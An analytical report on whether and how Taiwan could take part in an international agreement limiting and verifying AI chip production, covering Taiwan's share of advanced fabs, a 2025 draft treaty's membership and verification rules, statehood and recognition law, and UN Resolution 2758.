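# Taiwan's contested statehood and an international agreement on AI compute

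## Why an agreement on AI chips needs Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including most of those that train and run the leading AI systems. Taiwan is also outside the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it cannot sign most treaties. An international agreement on AI chips therefore needs some other way to include Taiwan.

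In this report, a "compute agreement" is any international agreement that would limit, track or verify the making, ownership or use of AI chips. Researchers have proposed several kinds, but none is in force. The fullest draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

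### Where AI chips come from

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. NVIDIA designs most of these chips but sends the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in a plant called a fab. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. According to the OECD survey *The chip landscape*, the chips that run AI in data centres come from processes of 3, 4 and 5 nanometres. To run these processes, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

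To turn a finished wafer into AI chips, another plant has to cut it up and mount each processor beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base. This is called advanced packaging. The leading method, CoWoS, belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry.

How much of this happens in Taiwan depends on what one counts. Journalists most often cite "over 90%". DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives this figure for both Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI. Scher and colleagues likewise put TSMC's share of the advanced processors inside AI chips at around 90%. These figures are the most relevant to a compute agreement, but they are rough. They come without a stated cut-off for "most advanced", and TSMC's share is no longer quite the same as Taiwan's, since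 the company also makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona.

Revenue figures are firmer but cover a broader market. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on the website of Taiwan's overseas missions, gives TSMC 72.3% of world foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That share includes TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan and covers both old and new processes. For Taiwan as a whole, the book reports a projected 78.6% of the foundry market in 2025. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44% in 2026. That figure is lower because IDC's "Foundry 2.0" market also includes companies that manufacture chips of their own design, such as Intel.

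Inspectors would care more about where the fabs are. In the most recent count, the OECD found that as of September 2025, fabs in Taiwan (listed as "Chinese Taipei") could start 1.55 million wafers a month for advanced logic chips, against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. But the OECD sets the threshold for "advanced" at 20 nanometres, so its count includes a lot of capacity that could not make a current AI chip. Using a stricter threshold, Van Gerven's older *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reported that Taiwan had 68% of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below, and 80% of capacity that uses EUV machines. His numbers seem to come from the same research as TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023), so they are about three years old.

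Taiwan's share of packaging is harder to measure. *Taiwan at the Core* puts its projected share of packaging and testing at 48.1% in 2025, down from more than 55% in 2021. But this figure covers mainly independent packaging firms, because foundries seldom publish their packaging revenue. It leaves out much of TSMC's CoWoS work, the packaging that matters for AI, so Taiwan's share of advanced packaging is probably much higher. TSMC aims for a CoWoS capacity of 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng, and demand has exceeded supply since 2023. Some of the excess work has gone to Amkor, an American firm, and Intel is offering a rival method from plants in the United States.

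Even the best of these numbers would be a poor basis for a treaty limit. The OECD warns that its data suppliers fill gaps with estimates, have patchy records of which fab runs which process, and probably undercount China. "Wafer starts" also measure the most wafers a fab could process. To convert them into a count of AI chips, an inspector would need to know how many chips fit on a wafer and how many of those work, which the data don't include.

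Taiwan's share of advanced chip production will probably fall. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that leading-edge production would spread to the United States, Europe and Japan by 2032. The OECD's list of planned fabs also shows more new advanced capacity in the United States (0.62 million wafers a month) than in Taiwan (0.47 million). If companies build all of it, Taiwan will still have the larger total, at about 2.0 million wafers a month compared with 1.5 million in the United States. A compute agreement concluded in the next several years would therefore still need to include Taiwan.

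### What an agreement could ask of a producer

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. A government may be able to hide a data centre, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. But few plants can make the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. If inspectors count each chip as it leaves the plant and keep track of it from then on, they don't have to search for it later.

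Drawing on both works, one can list what a compute agreement might ask of a producer:

- Reports of production: how many wafers the fab started, how many AI chips came out, and who received them.
- Access for inspectors, to the fab itself and to the plants that make the memory and do the testing, packaging and assembly. Under the 2025 draft, any plant where monitoring is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips.
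- Tracking of each chip until it reaches a declared data centre. The draft asks for 14 days' notice before any transfer. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that prove their own rough location, by answering signals from servers in known places so that the delay gives away the distance.
- Export licences, which the producer's government would refuse to buyers outside the agreement.
- Limits on output. The draft would allow a yearly cap, high enough to replace ageing chips and low enough to stop a country from stockpiling them and then walking out.

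An agreement on AI chips needs a government with authority over the plants that make them. That government must be able to make TSMC open its books and admit inspectors, hold suspect shipments at the port, and prosecute managers who file false reports. In Taiwan, only the authorities in Taipei can do that. Washington has leverage because TSMC's fabs depend on American equipment and customers, but it has no police or customs officers on the island. Beijing claims the island but has none there either.

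### Two governments and one China

The Republic of China (ROC) dates from 1912, when revolutionaries ended the last imperial dynasty. Taiwan was then a Japanese colony, which Japan had taken from China in 1895. ROC forces took over the island after Japan's defeat in 1945. By then the ROC's Nationalist government was fighting a civil war with the Communists on the mainland, which it lost. The Communists proclaimed the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing in October 1949, and the ROC government moved to Taipei that December. Each government claimed to be the only lawful government of all of China, including Taiwan, though the PRC has never governed the island. The United States and many of its allies backed the ROC's claim for two decades, until the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the PRC in 1971. The United States switched its recognition to the PRC in 1979. The ROC government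 stopped treating the Communist government as a rebellion in 1991, and Taiwan has since become a democracy, but its official name is still "Republic of China".

The one-China *principle* is Beijing's position that there is one China, Taiwan is part of it, and the PRC is its sole legal government. Other governments have their own one-China *policies*, and the wording varies. The United States recognises the PRC as the sole legal government of China, but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Canada, in 1970, "took note" of Beijing's claim. Such wording lets a government keep its embassy in Beijing and deal with Taipei through unofficial channels, without conceding that Beijing has the right to sign agreements for Taiwan. Negotiators of a compute agreement will have to work within these positions, because Chinese diplomats will resist any text that treats Taiwan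 as a state, and American diplomats will resist any text that treats it as a province of the PRC.

### The draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that some models trained by 2025 exceed it.

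To make these limits checkable, the draft would require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a group small enough to go undeclared could not easily complete a forbidden run. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all groups above the threshold, and would then update the register every 90 days.

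An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and the PRC as its first members. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. Each would also hold a veto over the technical body that coordinates inspections, and only the Council could amend the text. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is realistic because the two countries lead in AI, do not trust each other, and would have to be satisfied before any other country's signature mattered. They concede that neither government currently wants such an agreement, and they offer the text as an illustration.

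In their commentary on Article III, which sets up the Council, they write that Taiwan "complicates our agreement concept" and suggest nuclear inspections as a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States, and they think "a similar arrangement could be worked out" for chips. They also suggest that Taiwan could make declarations of adherence, stating that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles and will accept both routine inspections and those that another party demands on suspicion.

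The proposal is a sensible place to start, but it is only a sketch, and its nuclear analogy is weaker than it claims. It describes Taiwan as never having signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the ROC signed it in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. The nuclear arrangement could therefore build on a promise Taipei had made as a recognised government, whereas a compute agreement would have no earlier promise of that kind.

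### The rule against non-parties

A declaration of adherence would give Taiwan duties but not the rights of a party, which are very valuable under this draft.

The draft's preamble defines the parties as "States". Article I lets only parties own or operate AI chips or chipmaking capacity that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any state or company outside the agreement. They would also need special authorisation to sell outsiders ordinary advanced chips, including those made on processes as old as 28 nanometres. Read literally, the draft would forbid Taiwan to run the fabs on which the agreement's monitoring depends, and TSMC could not count on new EUV machines from the Netherlands. The world would lose most of its supply of AI chips unless the parties ignored Article I.

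Scher and colleagues intend the rule to reward joining with the right to make and hold chips, so that no country gains by staying out. That incentive works on a government that could join but prefers not to. Taiwan might be willing to accept every obligation in the text and still be unable to join.

Beijing could argue that the PRC's signature already covers Taiwan. But each party must prevent forbidden activity within its own borders and jurisdiction, and the PRC cannot enforce anything in a Taiwanese fab. Taipei would reject Beijing's argument outright, and Washington very probably would too. Drafters could instead replace "States" in the preamble with a wider term and admit Taiwan under another name, as a few trade and fisheries bodies have done. Or they could keep the membership rule and add an exception that counts plants in Taiwan as a party's plants for as long as they accept the agreed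 inspections. The exception seems closest to what Scher and colleagues have in mind, although their commentary on Article III includes no draft of it.

Both the wider term and the exception would need Beijing's consent, because the Council decides by consensus. The draft also requires the Council's unanimous approval for each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties. Taiwan would therefore need the PRC's agreement every time TSMC bought a machine from abroad, even if Taiwan counted as a full party. Scher and colleagues included this check because a fab can produce chips for many years, and they feared that a country might join, build up an industry and withdraw. For Taiwan, the check would let the government that claims its territory block equipment purchases on which the future of its largest company depends.

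Article XII is a graver difficulty because it would permit a party, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware where there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence. It applies to non-parties as well as parties. The draft forbids using such action as a pretext for taking territory, and it prohibits annexation. But Beijing holds that Taiwan is already Chinese territory, and could argue that the ban on annexation does not apply there. Taipei seems very unlikely to open its fabs under a text with that gap. Many people in Taiwan regard the fabs as a "silicon shield" that helps to deter an attack.

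### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments are discussing a much looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to conclude during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the reach of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

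The idea had been under discussion for some months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. The case for urgency has grown stronger since then. In The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute describes current safety methods as having "significant limitations". Burnham's government has also put the international effort ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It is uncertain whether the larger powers will follow. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

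The G20, which consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, includes the PRC but not Taiwan. Taiwan's absence may do little harm to the compact as announced, because the four guardrails concern the companies that develop AI, few of the leading ones are Taiwanese, and the announcement mentions neither chips nor Taiwan.

Taiwan's absence would matter as soon as the talks turned to hardware, which could happen early. Scher and colleagues outline a path from today's diplomacy to their full agreement, and its first stage includes tracking AI chips and making limited declarations of the results, long before any binding limits. If the G20 took even that step, its members, including China, would be deciding how to count the output of Taiwan's fabs without Taiwan taking part.

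## Statehood, recognition and the power to make binding agreements

The draft agreement of November 2025 would admit only "States", and international lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether Taiwan is one. Negotiators may not have to settle that question. People often confuse it with three others: whether other governments recognise Taiwan, whether it belongs to the UN, and whether it can make agreements that bind it. For most countries the answer to all four is yes, so the distinctions rarely matter. They matter for Taiwan because treaty drafters can work around some of these problems more easily than others.

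### The Montevideo criteria

Lawyers generally take the standard definition of a state from the Montevideo Convention, according to *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, a note by the American Society of International Law. The United States and 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed the convention in 1933. Under its first article, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

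Taiwan has a permanent population. Its territory is clear in practice: the main island, the Penghu islands, and Kinmen and Matsu, which lie close to the Chinese coast. Some lawyers read the ROC constitution as still claiming the mainland, but many states have unsettled borders. Taiwan also has an elected government with its own courts, taxes and army. Gazzini (2023), in *Statehood in troubled waters*, regards it as undisputed that Taiwan meets these three criteria.

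The capacity to enter into relations is more open to argument, because it requires independence, meaning that no other government may decide the entity's foreign policy. Beijing can persuade other governments not to deal with Taipei, but it doesn't decide what Taipei signs. In *Talking Points*, a 2025 lecture on Taiwan's trade agreements, Hsieh counts nine agreements similar to free trade agreements and more than 30 on investment. In September 2026 Taiwan launched a World Alliance for Disaster Management, which President Lai Ching-te described as the first intergovernmental organisation that Taiwan had led and founded in 55 years (Huljak, *A table, not a seat*, 2026).

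At least one foreign court has applied the four criteria for statehood to Taiwan. After a Singapore Airlines plane crashed at Taipei in 2000, a Quebec court had to decide whether Taiwan's aviation authority could claim the immunity of a foreign state. In 2003 it found that Taiwan met all four criteria, although Canada does not recognise Taiwan as a state.

### Whether a state needs recognition

Under the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets the criteria for statehood, and recognition only acknowledges this. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognise it. Hsieh reports that international lawyers generally hold the declaratory theory, and the Montevideo Convention makes a state's political existence independent of recognition. The constitutive theory also has the odd result that the same place could be a state for some governments and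 not for others.

As of October 2026, 12 governments had formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, seven of them in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). The other five are the Holy See, Eswatini, Palau, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu. Beijing refuses diplomatic relations with any government that recognises the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Ten governments have switched to Beijing since 2016, most recently Honduras in 2023 and Nauru in 2024.

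A government that switches recognition from Taipei to Beijing is not necessarily ruling on whether Taiwan is a state. In *Talking Points*, a lecture on Chinese law in the same series, Ling stresses that international law distinguishes a state from its government. In 1979, Washington changed which government it accepted as China's but kept its existing agreements with Taiwan in force. An American appeals court held in 1992 that the switch had not altered Taiwan's "status as a nation".

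The best-known objection to Taiwan's statehood comes from the lawyer James Crawford, who accepted the declaratory theory. In the 2006 edition of his standard work on the creation of states, he concluded that Taiwan was not a state because it had not unequivocally claimed to be separate from China and other states did not recognise it as separate. Ling calls the lack of a clear declaration the "standard explanation", but asks whether international law requires a state to declare that it is one.

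Gazzini replies that Taipei has claimed statehood many times. It has repeatedly applied to join the UN, which admits only states. In 2005 it called the ROC's sovereignty and independence "undeniable", and in 2022 its foreign ministry stated that neither the ROC nor the PRC is subordinate to the other. This evidence weakens Crawford's objection but doesn't fully answer it. The ROC also called itself a sovereign state in the 1950s, when it claimed to govern all of China, so a claim to sovereignty is not always a claim to be separate from China. The 2022 statement comes closer to claiming separation. But Ling points to two provisions of the ROC constitution that lawyers generally read as accepting one China, and he expects repealing them would trigger the PRC's Anti-Secession Law, which authorises force against secession. Taipei therefore has good reason to leave its claim a little unclear,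 and a compute agreement should not require it to clarify.

Roth (2009), in *The Entity that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, argues that statehood depends on how other states tacitly treat an entity, not on what the entity declares. He finds Taiwan's status indeterminate on that test, because governments deny that it is a state but often deal with it as one. This still seems accurate, and it suggests that negotiators would waste their time looking for a legal answer that everyone accepts.

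### Who may join a treaty

Every treaty open to new members needs a participation clause, which sets out who may become a party. A United Nations handbook on treaty drafting, from about 2003, gives two standard versions, both of which would exclude Taiwan.

The conventions on chemical weapons and landmines use the "all States" formula, which allows any state to join. The question of what counts as a state then falls to the depositary, who keeps the original text and receives each government's signature and ratification. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. Successive Secretaries-General have insisted that they have no power to decide the question, and since 1973 they have followed the General Assembly's practice. For Taiwan, that means Resolution 2758, and according to the handbook, the Secretary-General will not accept Taiwan's instruments (the formal documents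 by which a government joins a treaty). The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's status remains 'unsettled'* recounts that in March 2007 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon returned a Taiwanese document that Nauru had passed on.

Under the "Vienna formula", a treaty lists who may join instead of leaving open which entities count as states. It admits members of the UN or its specialised agencies, parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and any other state that the General Assembly invites. Diplomats developed it during the Cold War, when a permanent member of the Security Council could veto a country's entry to the UN but not its entry to an agency such as the World Health Organization.

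Joining an agency can also change how the UN treats an entity. A United Nations summary of depositary practice cites the Cook Islands, whose foreign affairs and defence were New Zealand's responsibility. UN lawyers at first doubted that the islands were a state. After the World Health Organization admitted them in 1984 and other agencies followed, the Secretary-General began to count them under the "all States" formula. Taiwan could try the same route if any UN agency made it a full member, which helps to explain why Beijing fights its admission to even the most technical bodies.

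Drafters can also specify which kinds of entity may join a treaty. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea is open to states, Namibia (not yet independent at the time), certain self-governing territories, and international organisations. Taiwan fits none of these categories, since it could qualify as a self-governing territory only if the UN recognised it as one. Other agreements use terms that do cover Taiwan, such as "separate customs territory" at the World Trade Organization and "fishing entity" in several fisheries treaties.

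A less familiar technique is to open a treaty to any government invited to a particular conference. In 1963 a protocol on sugar was open to any government that had received an invitation to the UN's sugar conference. Southern Rhodesia, a British territory, asked to join. It was not an independent state, but the Secretary-General concluded that the council running the sugar agreement had enough authority to decide whether the territory could take part. A compute agreement could likewise be open to any government or authority that the founding conference invites. The dispute would then be about whom to invite, and the treaty would not have to describe Taiwan.

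The Secretary-General's refusal applies only to treaties for which he is the depositary, so the choice of depositary matters. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has three: the British, American and Soviet (now Russian) governments. The handbook explains that Cold War negotiators used joint depositaries when they wanted every country to take part but could not acknowledge certain governments. Each depositary could accept papers from a government that another would have turned away. If Washington and Beijing were joint depositaries of a compute agreement, Taipei could deposit its papers in Washington without Beijing having to receive them, though Beijing would still have to approve a text that allowed this.

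### Whether signing implies recognition

A government might accept any of these clauses and still worry that signing with Taiwan would amount to recognising it. The argument is that a binding compute agreement would be a treaty, that concluding a treaty with an entity means accepting it as a state, and that a government cannot undo this recognition by denying it.

The agreement would probably be a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines treaties as agreements between states, but it also allows for agreements with other subjects of international law. Hsieh notes that the International Court of Justice has accepted even the minutes of a meeting as a treaty where they were binding. Drafters could avoid the label by making the agreement non-binding, but inspectors would then depend on Taiwan's goodwill for access.

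The inference from treaty to recognition is much weaker. Recognition can be implied, but only from conduct that shows an unequivocal intention to recognise. Hsieh gives an American example from 1929, when Chiang Kai-shek's government in Nanjing claimed money under an insurance policy that an earlier Chinese government had signed. A federal appeals court held that the United States had implicitly recognised Chiang's government, based on several factors that included a treaty between them. However, that case concerned which government represented China. Singapore's Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for Taiwan, holding that an agreement between Singapore and Taiwan showed cooperation but no intention to recognise.

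Whether an agreement with Taiwan implies recognition depends on the signing government's intention, which its own statements usually settle. In Hsieh's view, a government can sign extensive agreements with Taiwan without implying recognition, so long as it says it upholds its one-China policy. The United States, for example, still does not recognise Taiwan, although the American and Taiwanese representative offices have signed about 370 agreements since 1979.

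Most governments use careful wording to avoid implying recognition. Hsieh finds that they write "authorities" where an investment treaty would normally have "state", and "arrangement" or "agreement" in place of "treaty". A Thai agreement that Gazzini cites avoids mentioning territory by referring to the laws of "either relevant place". Few of these texts include an express disclaimer, but the European Union put one in its 2016 agreement with Kosovo, which some EU members do not recognise. Article 2, quoted in a commentary by the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), provides that none of the agreement's terms constitute recognition by the EU or its members. A compute agreement would do well to copy this clause without adding that Taiwan is part of China, since Taipei could not sign that.

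A disclaimer protects the government that signs, but it may not reassure Beijing. Hsieh thinks it would be an exaggeration to say that Taiwan's agreements imply recognition, but argues that together they make the distinction between recognition and non-recognition less clear. Roth similarly thinks that Taiwan's case for statehood improves as it builds relationships inconsistent with Beijing's claim to control Taiwan's external affairs. So Beijing has a coherent reason to object even to an agreement that doesn't change anyone's legal position on its own. Beijing warned Washington against agreements of an "official nature" after the US–Taiwan trade agreement of 2023.

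### Four comparisons

Other entities combine the four attributes differently.

| | Meets the criteria for a state? | Recognised as a state? | UN member? | Makes binding agreements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Probably | By 12 governments, as the ROC | No | Yes, mostly through unofficial offices |
| Kosovo | Disputed | By many governments, but not by the EU as a body | No | Yes |
| Palestine | Disputed | By most governments | No, but an observer state since 2012 | Yes |
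| Hong Kong | No | No | No | Yes, in fields that Beijing permits |
| European Union | No | No | No | Yes, where its members have given it the power |

Kosovo is the most encouraging precedent for a drafter. Spain, which does not recognise it, went to court to keep Kosovo's telecoms regulator out of an EU agency open to "third countries". Kassoti, in an introductory note to the judgment, explains that the EU's highest court allowed such participation in 2023 despite the lack of recognition. The court did annul the decision that had let Kosovo in, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the Commission's decision allowing Kosovo to participate* (2023) states that the reason was unrelated to Kosovo's status. The ruling covers only EU law, but it suggests that a looser word than "state", such as "country", can allow participation without recognition.

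Palestine's position is nearly the reverse of Taiwan's, because it is widely recognized but does not control much of the territory it claims. Since 2012 it has joined many treaties that are open to all states, including the statute of the International Criminal Court. Taiwan controls its territory, which matters more than recognition for an agreement that depends on getting inspectors into factories.

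Hong Kong was a party to the world trade agreement that preceded the WTO, and it belongs to the World Meteorological Organization, though no one considers it a state. Its participation has depended on permission from the government responsible for its foreign affairs, first Britain and now the PRC. Beijing might well let Taiwan into a compute agreement on those terms, but Taipei would refuse, because accepting would concede that it needs Beijing's permission.

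The European Union can join treaties because its members have transferred powers to it. That basis does not apply to Taiwan, but a compute agreement could use similar drafting. The International Coffee Agreement of 2000 provides that any reference to a "Government" includes the European Community. A compute agreement could keep the word "State" throughout and add one sentence extending a state's rights and duties to a named producer of chips.

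### What a drafter could change

Taiwan's power to make binding agreements is not the obstacle to its joining an international agreement on AI compute. Some scholars question whether its representative offices, which are technically private bodies, can bind governments, but Hsieh knows of no partner that has challenged an agreement on that ground. Its disputed statehood need not prevent it from joining either, provided that the participation clause does not limit participation to "States". Its absence from the UN would matter only if the drafters used the Vienna formula or made the Secretary-General the depositary.

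The main obstacle is recognition, because most governments will not sign a text that treats Taiwan as a state. Referring to Taiwan as a named entity and adding a disclaimer about its status would probably satisfy the United States and its allies, which already sign agreements with Taiwan on similar terms. China would not accept this wording unless it had political reasons to, and an agreement without China would not limit one of the two leading AI powers.

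## What UN Resolution 2758 decided about Taiwan

The UN Secretary-General relies on General Assembly Resolution 2758 of 25 October 1971 when he refuses treaty documents from Taipei. Beijing relies on it to keep Taiwan out of UN agencies and non-UN bodies such as Interpol. If Beijing's reading is right, a UN-run compute agreement could deal with Taiwan only as a province of the PRC.

### The vote of 25 October 1971

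The resolution does not contain the word "Taiwan", and its operative part is a single sentence. The UN General Assembly (1971) decided "to restore all its rights to the People's Republic of China" and to recognise its government's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations". It also decided "to expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the ROC's president, from the place they "unlawfully occupy" at the UN "and in all the organizations related to it".

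The United States had tried to seat both governments in the UN. The United Nations' *Political and security questions*, in the yearbook for 1971, describes its two draft resolutions. One would have given the PRC China's permanent seat on the Security Council and let the ROC stay in the General Assembly, without prejudging a later settlement between them. The other would have required a two-thirds majority for any proposal to remove the ROC.

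| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote first on the two-thirds rule (US motion) | 61 | 53 | 15 |
| Two-thirds rule | 55 | 59 | 15 |
| Vote separately on expelling Chiang's representatives (US motion) | 51 | 61 | 16 |
| Resolution 2758 | 76 | 35 | 17 |
| Seats for both governments | no vote | | |

The ROC's delegates announced before the final vote that they would take no further part. The resolution received two votes more than a two-thirds majority would have required, but some of that support came late. Tunisia, for example, had prepared its own drafts because it expected the two-thirds rule to pass, and it backed the resolution only after the rule failed.

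One of Tunisia's drafts would have let Taipei's delegates stay under the name "Formosa". Saudi Arabia proposed a seat for "the people of the island of Taiwan" until they could choose their future in a UN referendum. Tunisia withdrew its drafts and Saudi Arabia did not press its own, so the Assembly never voted on a separate seat for Taiwan.

### Beijing's argument

*China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the fullest official version of Beijing's case. It starts from the rule that a state survives a change of government. China joined the UN in 1945, and the paper argues that in 1949 a new government replaced the old one within the same state, whose territory did not change and included Taiwan. It concludes that whoever represents China at the UN also represents Taiwan, and that part of a state cannot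 have its own representatives there because the UN admits only states.

Some point out that the resolution never mentions Taiwan or the ROC. In response, the paper argues that the text could not refer to representatives of the "Republic of China" because Chiang's government had lost any right to that name in 1949. This fairly explains the reference to Chiang, but not why a resolution that supposedly settled a question of territory contains no statement about territory.

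Beijing's argument depends on Taiwan having been Chinese territory by 1949, and it relies on documents other than Resolution 2758 to show this. China's letter to the UN, *Letter dated 29 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2025), cites the Cairo Declaration of 1943 and the Potsdam Proclamation of 1945, in which the Allies called for Japan to return Taiwan to China. Whether those declarations were enough to transfer the island is a separate dispute. If they were, the Assembly had nothing left to decide about Taiwan's status in 1971, and if they weren't, nothing in the resolution's text transfers it either.

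The Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (People's Daily), made a newer argument in *联大第2758号决议权威不容撼动* (2026), published for the resolution's 55th anniversary. The article invokes estoppel, the rule that can stop a government from going back on a position it has taken. It claims that all 183 governments with diplomatic ties to Beijing confirmed the one-China principle in writing and may not now deny it. Some did confirm it, but others, including the United States and Canada, chose wording that did not endorse Beijing's claim to Taiwan, and estoppel could bind them only to what they wrote.

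### What governments thought they were voting for

Some supporters of the resolution shared Beijing's view. Albania, which introduced it, declared the day after it passed that the UN had rejected "two Chinas" and "one China, one Taiwan" for ever. Algeria had argued during the debate that Taiwan was an internal Chinese matter and that "Formosa" had never been a member, so it could get a seat only by applying as a new one.

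Others who voted in favour took a narrower view in their explanations, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *1977th Plenary Meeting* (1971). Belgium understood the resolution to decide only who represented the Chinese state. It added that if Taiwan's delegates had wanted to stay on behalf of another state, the Assembly should have debated that separately. Israel said its vote recognised the PRC's right to represent China and was not a vote to expel a member. Trinidad and Tobago would have voted against the expulsion clause if given the chance, and hoped for a negotiated settlement of all the claims. These are only three of the 76 votes in favour, but they are hard to reconcile with the position paper's claim that an "overwhelming majority" recognised Taiwan as part of China.

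The procedure is stronger evidence for the narrow reading. Under Article 6 of the UN Charter, the Assembly can expel a member only on the Security Council's recommendation, and only for persistent violations of the Charter. Honduras raised this objection on the day of the vote, in the UN General Assembly's *1976th Plenary Meeting*. Supporters of the resolution replied that China was remaining a member and the Assembly was choosing which government represented it, which required only a simple majority. The position paper repeats this defence with approval. But if the Assembly was deciding only who represented China, Beijing cannot easily claim that the vote also settled who owns Taiwan.

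It is also unclear whether the Assembly could have settled the second question. The Assembly can decide whose delegates to seat, but Chen (2023), in *Breaking Through the Challenges of Taiwan’s International Engagement*, argues that it has no legal authority to make the final decision on whether Taiwan is a state. Its resolutions are generally recommendations, except on the UN's internal business.

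The record supports Beijing in one respect, because in 1971 both governments insisted that Taiwan was part of China. Ireland remarked that Taipei claimed to represent the whole of China, not Taiwan. Delegates who said "China" that week had little reason to think the word excluded Taiwan. Beijing had also warned in August that it would have nothing to do with the UN if the Assembly seated two Chinas or treated Taiwan's status as undetermined. Members who voted yes knew that seating Beijing's delegation meant removing Taipei's, which is good evidence that they accepted a single Chinese seat. They could do so without agreeing on who owned the island.

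### The American and Taiwanese readings

In May 2024 a US deputy assistant secretary of state set out the American position that the resolution does not endorse Beijing's one-China principle, limit other countries' dealings with Taiwan, constitute a UN position on Taiwan's ultimate status, or rule out Taiwan's meaningful participation in the UN system.

The text and the debate support the first three. The fourth is also right, but it helps Taiwan less than it seems to. As Algeria noted, Taiwan could become a member in its own right only through a new application. That would need the Security Council's recommendation, which the PRC can veto. Without membership, Taiwan depends on invitations from UN bodies in which Beijing has a great deal of influence.

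Taipei goes further than Washington. In its official *Taiwan's rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (2022), it holds that the resolution gives the PRC no authority to represent Taiwan in the UN system, and that only Taiwan's elected government has that right. Its foreign ministry added in 2025 that the PRC has never governed the island (Taipei Times, 2025).

Taipei is right that the resolution's text does not authorize the PRC to represent Taiwan. Its argument that the PRC cannot represent Taiwan without controlling it is weaker. Between 1949 and 1971 the ROC held the UN seat for all of China while governing almost none of the mainland, and its delegate told the Assembly in 1971 that this had not changed its legal status. If a government could represent territory it did not control then, the PRC can do so now, provided that Taiwan belongs to China. Taipei's reading therefore also depends on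 whether Taiwan belongs to China, which the resolution leaves open. Taipei's practical argument is stronger, because a delegation from Beijing cannot keep promises about Taiwanese factories.

### How UN officials apply the resolution

The UN's practice supports Beijing's position better than the resolution's text does. Officials in the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, have long treated Taiwan as part of the PRC. When Ban Ki-moon returned Taiwan's papers in 2007, he said the UN considered Taiwan "for all purposes to be an integral part" of the PRC. The United States and other governments objected, and according to Chen, Ban then confirmed that the UN would stop using the phrase "Taiwan is a part of China".

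His retreat did not change much. Two internal legal memorandums in the UN's *Juridical Yearbook* for 2010 take the same position as his original letter. The first concludes from Resolution 2758 that the UN considers Taiwan "a province of China with no separate status", and tells staff to write "Taiwan, Province of China". The second, on registering Taiwanese representatives of non-governmental organisations, says the authorities in Taipei are not a government and do not exercise any governmental powers. Beijing's position paper quotes both as the UN's official view.

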